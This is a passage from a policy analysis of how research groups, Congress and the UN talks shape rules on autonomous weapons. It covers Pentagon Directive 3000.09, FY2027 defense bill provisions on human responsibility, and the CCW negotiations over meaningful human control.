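Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS made the most ambitious proposal for the update. Their paper, *Defining Autonomy*, argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that does the damage, while the important decisions are moving into the software that commands it. This software combines sensor data and decides which drone should strike which target. Bondar and Mande would count any "agent" as an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a single munition or is software that directs many of them.

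Bondar and Mande rely mainly on evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's forces use around 400 types of drone and track them with Delta, a battlefield program that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. A single small attack drone can still occupy three to six people, so the pressure to automate is strong. The evidence that anyone has automated the whole process is weaker, and the brief is inconsistent about it. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

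The new CSIS definition may change less than it seems to. The current directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its target, and it defines an operator as a person. If software picks a target and sends a drone to hit it with nobody involved, the combination arguably already counts as an autonomous weapon. The CSIS wording would still help by making it clear that the Pentagon has to test and review the software as well as the drone.

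This definition would still exclude software that only recommends targets to a person. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That much broader definition would probably include the Maven Smart System, and perhaps a program that only labels buildings in satellite images. The drafters would have to choose between the two.

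Either version would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new AI models, because a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires a new senior review. If targeting software counted as a weapon, three busy senior officials might have to review it every few months. Bondar and Mande, who want the United States to move faster, don't explain how the reviews could be done quickly enough. A lighter process for routine updates might work, but it would need a definition of "routine".

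Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 24, 2026) proposes more modest changes. It would keep the directive's structure and settle some cases that the definitions leave open, starting with the meaning of "specific target group". Once an operator has selected such a group, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack it. The directive's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks.

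Suppose scouts spot a tank formation and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the operator's original choice covers tanks that nobody has identified since, and it is unclear who would answer for a mistake. Contractors have an obvious interest in that reading, because it would make it easier to call a swarm that searches for its own targets semi-autonomous and so avoid the senior review.

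Some weapons could move from one category to the other with little or no change to the hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find, track and attack a target on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. A change in policy could remove that step.

The article also recommends that the Pentagon explain where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit. It proposes no wording for this and no limit on how far or how long a swarm may search. Its advice is therefore easier to accept than the CSIS proposal, but the drafters would still have to make the hardest decisions.

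### Gallego's questions and the missed date

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, took a different approach and asked what could go wrong if the Pentagon hurried. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) requested answers to six questions within two weeks:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targets that decision-support systems recommend;
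- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries wanted to use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases or overflight rights abroad;
- how it was balancing speed against the danger that enemies would trick a weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians;
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries;
- whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on or passing through their territory, and how often they received briefings;
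- who was responsible for limiting civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone office, had its own staff for this.

The question about bases is the most original. It gives a commander who cares little about arms control a selfish reason to test weapons properly. Two of the questions mention decision-support systems, so Gallego, like Bondar and Mande, was considering more than the weapons the directive now covers. His footnotes cite only the directive and the memorandum, so nothing in the letter indicates that a research group supplied the ideas. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. The Senate's draft defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

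As of December 6, 2026, searches of news coverage and the web found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update due in September, and no statement that it was late. The department could have issued the update without announcing it, although it published the 2023 version on the day it took effect. Congress should know either way because of the 30-day reporting rule.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with its plans for using autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and an internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones including career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress about the command's powers and the choice of a commander by January 7, but no revised directive.

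Bondar and Mande had similarly recommended that one institution take charge of the software that coordinates drones, and thought a command built around the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group could do it. But as they note in their brief, Hegseth had told Congress on April 29 that such a command was coming. That was more than a month before the memorandum they were responding to, so the similarity isn't evidence that the Pentagon followed their advice.

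### Writing the directive and commenting on it

Scharre and Horowitz had a kind of influence on the directive that no outside proposal has matched. The phrase about human judgment survived a change of drafters and two changes of administration, and Scharre calls it a centerpiece of the American position in UN talks. But neither man could decide alone. Carter had to sign the first version and his successor Kathleen Hicks the second, other offices had duties and interests to protect, and in 2023 the schedule and earlier reforms determined much of the work. Their contribution as scholars is also hard to separate from what any competent official would have written. Any drafter, for example, would have had to divide up the duties of an office that no longer existed.

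After they left, they could no longer follow the process. Horowitz wrote in June that the substance of the update "remains unknown". He kept a reputation that led reporters and the Council on Foreign Relations to ask for his opinion, and an equally good analyst without his former job might not have had that reputation. Elbridge Colby, formerly of CNAS, runs the Pentagon policy office responsible for the directive. If his staff are drafting the update, a former think tank analyst is again better placed to shape it than anyone who has published a proposal.

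Outsiders have more influence on how people understand the text after it appears, as Scharre had with his 2023 commentary. They can also offer drafters usable language, and the CSIS brief is more helpful for this than the Just Security article because it supplies a definition they could copy. CSIS could fairly claim to have influenced the new directive if it used that definition almost word for word. The claim would be much weaker if the directive merely extended to targeting software, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues had suggested that a year earlier and the war in Iran had given the Pentagon its own reasons to do it.

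## Commissions, testimony and the annual defense bill

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, but only Congress can turn the directive's rules into law. Congress usually makes such changes through the annual defense bill, because it passes nearly every year. Staff of the House and Senate armed services committees prepare a draft before the members meet to amend it, so a research group that wants a clause in the bill does best to reach the staff early.

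Analysts brief congressional staff in private, testify at hearings, serve on commissions that Congress sets up, or send wording that staff can copy into a bill. Some of the aides who receive that wording may be donor-funded fellows. An event like CSET's conference with Representative John Moolenaar can lead to a briefing but produces no legislative text. Hearings and commissions leave public records, but briefings and emailed drafts, which probably matter more, usually don't.

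### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, through that year's defense bill, and gave it 15 members. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12, and the defense and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who now funds CSET, was chairman. The vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense and had run CNAS. Jason Matheny was also a member.

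The commission also drew on published research, citing CSET's work on computer chips and foreign talent in its March 2021 final report. The commissioners had begun sending Congress recommendations in 2020, and they wrote many of them as draft legislation, which left congressional staff with less drafting to do.

Congress adopted some of these proposals. The fiscal 2021 defense act had the head of the Pentagon's joint AI center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and set up a task force to plan shared computing for academic researchers. Congress did not provide the $32 billion a year the commission wanted for nondefense AI research by 2026, and it never created the academy the commission proposed to train technologists for government. Counting adopted recommendations would be a poor measure of what the commission achieved, because it would give the new reporting line the same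 weight as the $32 billion. The adopted ideas also weren't always the commission's own, as scholars at Stanford had been campaigning for shared research computing too.

Critics objected to the members' business interests. Besides Schmidt, the commission included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. In December 2022, after the commission had closed, the Pentagon split a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among those four companies. CNBC reported that year that Schmidt had invested in dozens of AI companies while he chaired the commission. A former head of the government's ethics office called this a conflict of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had complied with all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any.

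The privacy group EPIC sued the commission over its secrecy. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission had to answer public records requests, and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

The conflict of interest is most troubling where the commission asked the government to spend more on AI, since its members' companies could expect some of the money. It matters less for the commission's opposition to a global ban on autonomous weapons, because the US government already opposed one.

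The commission's advice on nuclear weapons is easier to trace into law. The commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize their use, and to seek the same promise from China and Russia. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties introduced a bill to ban autonomous nuclear launches, and their announcement cited the commission. The fiscal 2025 defense act then included a statement of policy on the subject. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* notes that the statement upholds the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's 2026 draft proposed an outright prohibition.

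This is a documented case of lawmakers using a commission's recommendation, and most research groups can't show that lawmakers used theirs. But the commission had presented human control as existing policy, and it helped put in writing a rule that few people in Washington had opposed.

### Testimony and the reporting rule

Witnesses at a hearing submit dated written statements, which often end with recommendations. In April 2023 Matheny, by then head of RAND, testified alongside a Palantir executive to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee about AI and the Pentagon.

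Matheny recommended, among other things, that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry, to make companies report large clusters of AI chips, large training runs and the resulting models. Six months later, President Biden used the act in his executive order on AI to require reports on large clusters and on the training of the most powerful models.

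The match is fairly specific, since it covers both the legal power and the aim. It is also better evidence of influence than Jeff Alstott's later testimony, which came only weeks before the order. But other researchers were proposing similar reporting rules in 2023, and government lawyers had few ways to compel companies without a new law. Any influence was on an executive order, not a statute, and ended when President Trump revoked it.

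### The Senate committee's rules of June 2026

Congress had been moving in small steps toward regulating autonomous weapons. The Pentagon already had to report changes to Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2026 act also requires it to tell the defense committees whenever it waives the directive, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, called this step small but critical, and pointed out that it doesn't limit what the Pentagon can waive.

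The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 was far more ambitious. Section 1647, its main section on the subject, covered autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) proposes that a commander or operator must understand the setting in which an AI system works and be able to supervise it, intervene, stop it and ensure that it complies with the law. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgment. It would review each system during design and again before fielding, and train operators to question or override the system's output.

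The draft also required systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would have to run a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Targeting records like these could help settle Maven's role in the Minab strike.

NOTUS observed that the draft did not explain what appropriate human judgment would look like in practice. The definition of responsibility partly fills that gap, but an officer with the power to stop a system may still have only seconds to decide whether to do so. Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills settles how much time or information an operator needs. The bills also contain little about the earlier work of building a target list, the stage at which the outdated record of the school caused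 harm.

The draft also did not try to keep AI out of weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the draft would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the decision to strike. This overstates the draft's effect, because the directive's standard has never required a person to approve each shot.

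The committee gave much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Even if Congress passes all of these rules, there could still be too few people to carry them out.

The House took a lighter approach. Section 1524 of its bill, from Representative Sara Jacobs, required the Pentagon to update the directive and listed subjects the update must cover, but left the Pentagon to write the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the committee's description of the systems involved, which include any that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That description clearly covers decision-support systems like Maven.

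| Subject | Senate committee draft | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Law sets what commanders and operators must be able to do | Pentagon writes requirements into its directive |
| Advisory software | Covered if used in targeting | Covered if it materially influences decisions about force |
| Testing | Realistic trials and legal reviews | A subject for the updated directive |
| Failures | Repository of failures and near misses | Program to report incidents and vulnerabilities |

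The difference fits a wider pattern. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid, though both were trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

### Whose text was it?

The committee's language largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and it takes substantial portions from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is in the title of Kelly's bill. The ban on using AI to decide on a nuclear launch resembles one in a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed in March. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Sen. Slotkin, 2026) lists "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons" as the first of three uses to prohibit, and the committee's draft has nearly the same words.

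Slotkin also proposed barring AI from certain domestic surveillance and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and the committee adopted both bans. Her bill let the defense secretary waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, provided the system made no more errors than a trained person. The committee left out that waiver, along with a proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to bar AI from nuclear targeting, which would have been a broader limit than a ban on launch decisions.

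Kelly introduced his bill, *S. 4682* (2026), on June 4. Coons and Reed introduced theirs on June 8, and the committee finished its work on the whole defense bill on June 10. Two days is too little time to write a system of tiers, reviews and repositories, and Reed was the committee's senior Democrat, so his staff and the Republican majority's had probably agreed on most of the text before he introduced it. Any research group that shaped the text would have had to do so in the spring or earlier.

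Kelly introduced his bill on June 4, a day before Trump ordered the directive's revision. The bill was therefore not a response to the order, though the order may have made Kelly's colleagues more eager to act.

No research group is documented as having written the provisions. Just Security, which compared six Senate bills, traces the committee's text to the senators and credits no outside organization. After the committee had finished its draft, Michael Horowitz, who had led the directive's last revision, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law. Given that timing, his remark endorses the general idea but is not evidence that he shaped the text.

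Advocacy groups' efforts are better documented. On June 3 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other groups wrote to the leaders of both committees. The signers, who included a former general counsel of the Army and a former Pentagon director of AI policy, objected that the directive's standard was vague and had no basis in law. At a minimum, they wanted a human operator to decide whether to approve and engage each target.

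The committee's draft didn't give them that. It requires the ability to supervise and intervene, which a system that picks its own targets can satisfy. The draft did answer their complaint about the lack of a law, but their letter reached the committee only a week before the vote, when the Coons–Reed text was probably nearly finished. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco writes that the group's president welcomed the incident repository and the reviews of AI models as first steps, and that the group complained that the House had failed to strengthen human control.

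The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, entered the debate later, publishing Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) on October 22. McManus urged Congress to put robust guardrails in the fiscal 2027 bill so that the Pentagon would protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations. All three aims fit the Senate committee's draft, and safety and legal obligations also fit what the House asked for. But the committee had finished its draft four months earlier and the House had passed its bill in July, so McManus could only have helped to save provisions that already existed. She was also competing for attention with business, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) had gone to the same four committee leaders earlier that month.

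### Why similar wording proves little

The incident repository shows how easily a research group could claim too much credit. CSET recommended in April 2025 that the armed forces record AI errors in a central database, and a year later the Senate committee proposed something very similar. But Senator Adam Schiff's bill also included a repository, Jacobs had put a reporting program in the House bill, and aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. A committee aide could have got the idea from any of these, or from a pilot such as Kelly, who flew combat missions for the Navy.

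To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that CSET persuaded the committee. Suppose also that a repository would appear in the bill 90 percent of the time if CSET had persuaded the committee, and 60 percent of the time if it hadn't, because so many other people were asking for one. Finding a repository in the bill should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 27 percent.

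Now suppose the committee had copied an unusual definition that only CSET had published. If that would happen half the time when CSET had persuaded the committee and 2 percent of the time otherwise, the same calculation raises the estimate from 20 percent to about 86 percent. Unusual shared wording can therefore be strong evidence of influence, which is why the phrase in Kelly's title helps to show what the committee took from him. A general call for human judgment is weak evidence because many groups make it, and the committee could have taken it from almost any of them or from the directive itself.

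Groups' own scorecards rarely distinguish between provisions they advocated for and provisions they helped get passed. In its review of the fiscal 2026 act, Americans for Responsible Innovation put a check mark beside the provisions it had "directly advocated for". One of them, section 1533, sets up a team to create a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The label is honest, because the group claims only to have asked, but a donor could easily take the check marks to mean that it succeeded. A dated draft or an aide's account of where a clause came from would be much stronger evidence of influence, but aides have little reason to share credit with outsiders, and groups have reasons to keep their contacts private.

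Votes are no more reliable as a guide to a member's view of the AI provisions. Kelly got his AI language into the draft and then voted against the bill, which the committee approved 18 to 9. He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to giving the administration "another blank check" after the war with Iran.

### The negotiated bill

On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated. The negotiators worked from the version the Senate committee had reported on June 16 and the one the House had passed on July 22. The full Senate apparently never voted separately on its committee's AI rules, so their supporters had less bargaining power than if the whole chamber had backed them.

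The negotiators dropped some contested provisions. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported the next day that these included plans to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely. As of December 9, it was unconfirmed whether the Senate's definition of human responsibility, its incident repository or its ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions had survived.

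The early parts of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain several related provisions. Their headings cover autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, a pilot program on data security for AI systems, a plan for Army-style reconnaissance formations built around drones, and the deputy directors of the Pentagon's operational test office. Judging by the headings, most of these provisions are about acquiring and protecting the technology, and none is a general rule on the use of force.

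The fiscal 2026 act put its main AI provisions in Title XV, on cyber matters, and any compromise will most likely appear there. The Senate's approach will have prevailed if the new text sets out what "ultimate human responsibility" requires. If the text only orders another update of Directive 3000.09, as the House prefers, the Pentagon will decide how much human control the law demands. Both chambers still had to pass the negotiated bill before it could go to the president.

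## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols limit weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. More than a decade of meetings has produced a detailed draft but no binding rule on autonomous weapons. Several of the draft's ideas appeared earlier in papers by campaigners, researchers and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war.

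### From the first meeting to November 2026

The convention's members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They later set up a formal expert group, though most of its participants are diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | First informal meeting |
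| December 2016 | Governments create the formal expert group, which first meets in 2017 |
| 2019 | The group agrees on 11 nonbinding principles |
| November 2023 | Governments ask the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 |
| 2024 | The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduces a draft that he revises as the talks go on |
| September 2025 | 42 states call the draft ready for negotiation |
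| September 2026 | The group adopts a shortened version by consensus |
| November 21, 2026 | A review conference tells experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and leaves its legal force open |

The 2023 mandate did not specify what kind of instrument the elements were for, so states could work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. They had 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

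AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the November decision as a step forward, while the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), reported that the talks had collapsed. Both descriptions are defensible, because governments had never before agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but most of those present had wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

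### One objection is enough

Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if none of the convention's 128 parties objects, so a single state can block it without offering an alternative. The rule also covers procedure, which let Russia disrupt the November conference on its first day by blocking the agenda.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed up to the final night of the talks. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though nobody seemed to understand it. It became "protocol" and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate"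 an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and they had been removed by 3:30.

In this account, the majority had to make every concession. The talks would have stopped without an agreed mandate, and a state that saw no need for new rules could accept that outcome.

The Guardian wrote that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is right only if regulating a weapon means limiting its use, because in 2003 the members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

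Russia explained its position a week after the September session, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that existing law already applied to autonomous weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia could decline to join a protocol, since each one binds only the states that accept it. But a protocol would still give other governments a standard for judging Russian weapons, which is probably reason enough for Russia to block one.

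States that want strict rules can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Løvold thinks that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons must now do the same. They would get a stronger text, but the countries most likely to build the weapons in large numbers would not sign it.

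### What research groups do in Geneva

Research groups can't vote or object in the talks, but they can brief delegates and suggest wording. UNIDIR, the ICRC and the British campaign group Article 36 took part in the 2022 sessions (United Nations, 2022).

UNIDIR mostly teaches delegates. During the expert group's last session, it held four workshops, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Delegates answered legal questions about invented but realistic operations in which a force might use an autonomous weapon, in wars between states and in civil wars. The cases came from a compendium that UNIDIR (2026) had published in June. At the March session, UNIDIR had also previewed a field manual with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air.

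These exercises matter most for small delegations. A diplomat who covers several treaties and has no weapons engineer to consult can use a scenario to test whether a draft clause would stop a particular attack. UNIDIR depends on the trust and donations of rival governments, so it has good reason to explain the questions without telling governments how to answer them. This approach also makes its influence very hard to trace, because delegates don't usually credit a workshop for helping them understand a clause.

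Netta Goussac, a co-author of SIPRI's report on buying military AI, briefed delegates at the March session alongside Canada's defense department. The report treats procurement as the stage when armed forces turn general promises about human control into requirements for suppliers. A government co-host gives such a briefing some weight but may attract mainly delegates who already agree.

The ICRC comes closest to drafting, though it is not a research group. On the last day of the September 2025 session, delegates discussed wording that the ICRC had written, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. UNODA lists five working papers for 2026, one each from Egypt, Türkiye, the chair, the ICRC and a nongovernmental body called the Human Flag Association. None came from UNIDIR, SIPRI or Article 36, which relied on briefings, publications and conversations.

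The chair also consulted observers, including civil society groups, at an online meeting in January 2026, where he introduced changes to the draft (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

This access ended at the most important stage of the talks, on the evening of Friday, September 4, when the chair stopped the clock and moved the talks to another room. The Washington Post later reconstructed the final negotiations from documents and three people familiar with them. According to the summary of that story in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), American and Russian officials spent about 15 hours proposing changes in a session without cameras or civil society. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. Two years earlier, the United States had told the UN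 that it strongly supported civil society's role in "observing and contributing to" such discussions.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would stay under human control, and Article 36 argued that this promise meant little if the control was nominal. A person who presses a button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, would not have meaningful control. Delegates were using the phrase by 2014. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions", the ICRC's term for selecting and attacking targets.

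The term spread partly because nobody had defined it. Researchers then tried to make it more precise:

- Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS in 2015, asked that people make informed decisions about using a weapon, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a well-tested design to rely on.
- Article 36 in 2016 asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, time for a person to judge and intervene, and accountability.
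- The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, both at Delft University of Technology, proposed in 2018 that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its actions must be traceable to a person who understands it.
- SIPRI and the ICRC in 2020 described practical measures: limits on the weapon, such as its targets and how long it operates; limits on the place of use; and ways for people to supervise and step in.

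The joint SIPRI study was the most useful to negotiators, because a time limit is much easier to draft as a clause than a philosopher's condition. In 2021 the ICRC recommended limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale of use. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's December draft, tells states to restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also calls for a "defined perimeter" and for weapons that people can deactivate in time.

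This is strong evidence that outside work influenced the draft. The list is specific, the order is nearly the same, and the ICRC took part in the talks. SIPRI's share of the credit is harder to judge because it wrote the 2020 study with the ICRC. The list also predates the area limit in the Pentagon's 2023 directive and could have influenced that text too, though nothing public connects the two.

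The United States has consistently preferred its own standard of human judgment. Its delegates have argued that control differs from judgment because an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex. Article 36 had used a very similar example to argue for meaningful control, so the two sides agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Under the US standard, a government can decide for itself how much judgment is "appropriate", whereas a requirement for "meaningful" control exposes it to the objection that it has not done enough.

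The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and replaced "meaningful" with an adjective close to the Pentagon's. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By the last day of the September 2026 session, the text referred to "control and human judgment", according to Türkiye's delegate. A strict reader could argue from that word order that only the judgment has to be human, but Human Rights Watch (2026) says the report affirms the need for human control as well.

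Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and doesn't require constant human control over a weapon (United Nations). The title of a side event that week included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Campaigners had made human control the subject of the talks, but they lost the word "meaningful", which was meant to prevent governments from satisfying the requirement too easily.

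They lost supporting details as well. The July 2026 draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version has none of the four, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Diplomats could have found these words in many places, so they may not have come from the campaign. The first two are in Article 36's list from 2016, but the Pentagon's own AI principles of 2020 also require AI to be "traceable" and "reliable". The United States therefore probably objected more to putting these qualities in an international text than to the qualities themselves.

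According to the Washington Post, the negotiators also removed a provision for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The provision would not have been binding, and a check based on faulty records could still miss errors, but it was the part of the draft most relevant to what went wrong at the school in Minab.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The two-part approach would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or that are otherwise unacceptable, and set conditions for the rest. It replaced the demand for a complete ban, which would have raised awkward questions about air defense systems that many states already own.

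The proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest has no single author. Article 36 and other campaigners were promoting a mix of prohibitions and obligations by 2020. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest. France, Germany and five other European states put a two-part proposal to the talks in 2022. The UN Secretary-General endorsed the structure in his 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*, which called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and for regulation of all other types.

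The sides want to ban very different things. The European proposal concentrated on weapons that could not comply with existing law. The December 2025 draft does the same, prohibiting weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war. A government that already accepts those laws gives up nothing by agreeing to this. The draft's ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit is more useful, because it specifies what a commander should check, and it resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. But this clause includes the words "as required by" the laws of war, which tie it to existing duties too.

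The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asked for two additions so that the text would do more than restate existing law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

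The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, so a weapon that strikes it later may kill ordinary passengers. The chair's earlier drafts contained a version of this limit, but he had dropped it by July.

The proposed ban on antipersonnel weapons would have covered any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as a heat source of a certain size. The term is unusual, so it probably came from the campaign group Article 36. The group's *Target profiles* (2020) offered the concept as a "building block for definition" of the subject, and expanded on a statement the group had made in the talks in March 2019. The formal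 proposal for treaty text came about seven years after that statement, and it failed. Article 36 had already predicted that such a ban was unlikely soon.

Some of the final wording resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Paragraph 25 of the September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator. It also refers to a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that personnel have themselves chosen, for example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The directive has nearly the same phrase, "specific target group", with a tank formation as its example. No public record shows who proposed the phrase in Geneva, but the directive is its most likely origin.

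The chair's explanation also partly resolves the problem that Just Security raised about scattered tanks. Under his explanation, a system counts as autonomous if it selects for itself which objects in a general class to attack. He made the statement for the record, so later negotiators can cite it, but it is not part of the text.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari finds new uncertainty in the same paragraph. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final version covers components "operating together", so it might include a distant sensor that only sometimes sends data to a missile battery. States might then have to review that sensor as part of a weapon. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. The looser wording could unexpectedly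 benefit a group such as CSIS, which wants rules to cover targeting software as well as drones.

The September elements keep the two-part structure in a form that mostly repeats existing law. The November mandate doesn't mention it, because negotiators removed "prohibitions and restrictions", among other words, before dawn.

### Weapons already in service

Scholars at the University of Southern Denmark argue that the talks may overlook where the rules come from. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss wrote in 2018 that armed forces create norms, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate, by developing and using weapons, and that they can do this without any debate in Geneva. In 2021 Bode and Tom Watts applied the idea to air defense systems such as Patriot.

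As air defence systems became faster, operators who once tracked aircraft themselves came to supervise a machine, with only seconds to intervene. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces treated such accidents as isolated failures and came to accept such limited supervision as normal human control. A treaty that adopted this standard, or exempted existing systems, would give legal approval to a practice that no government openly chose.

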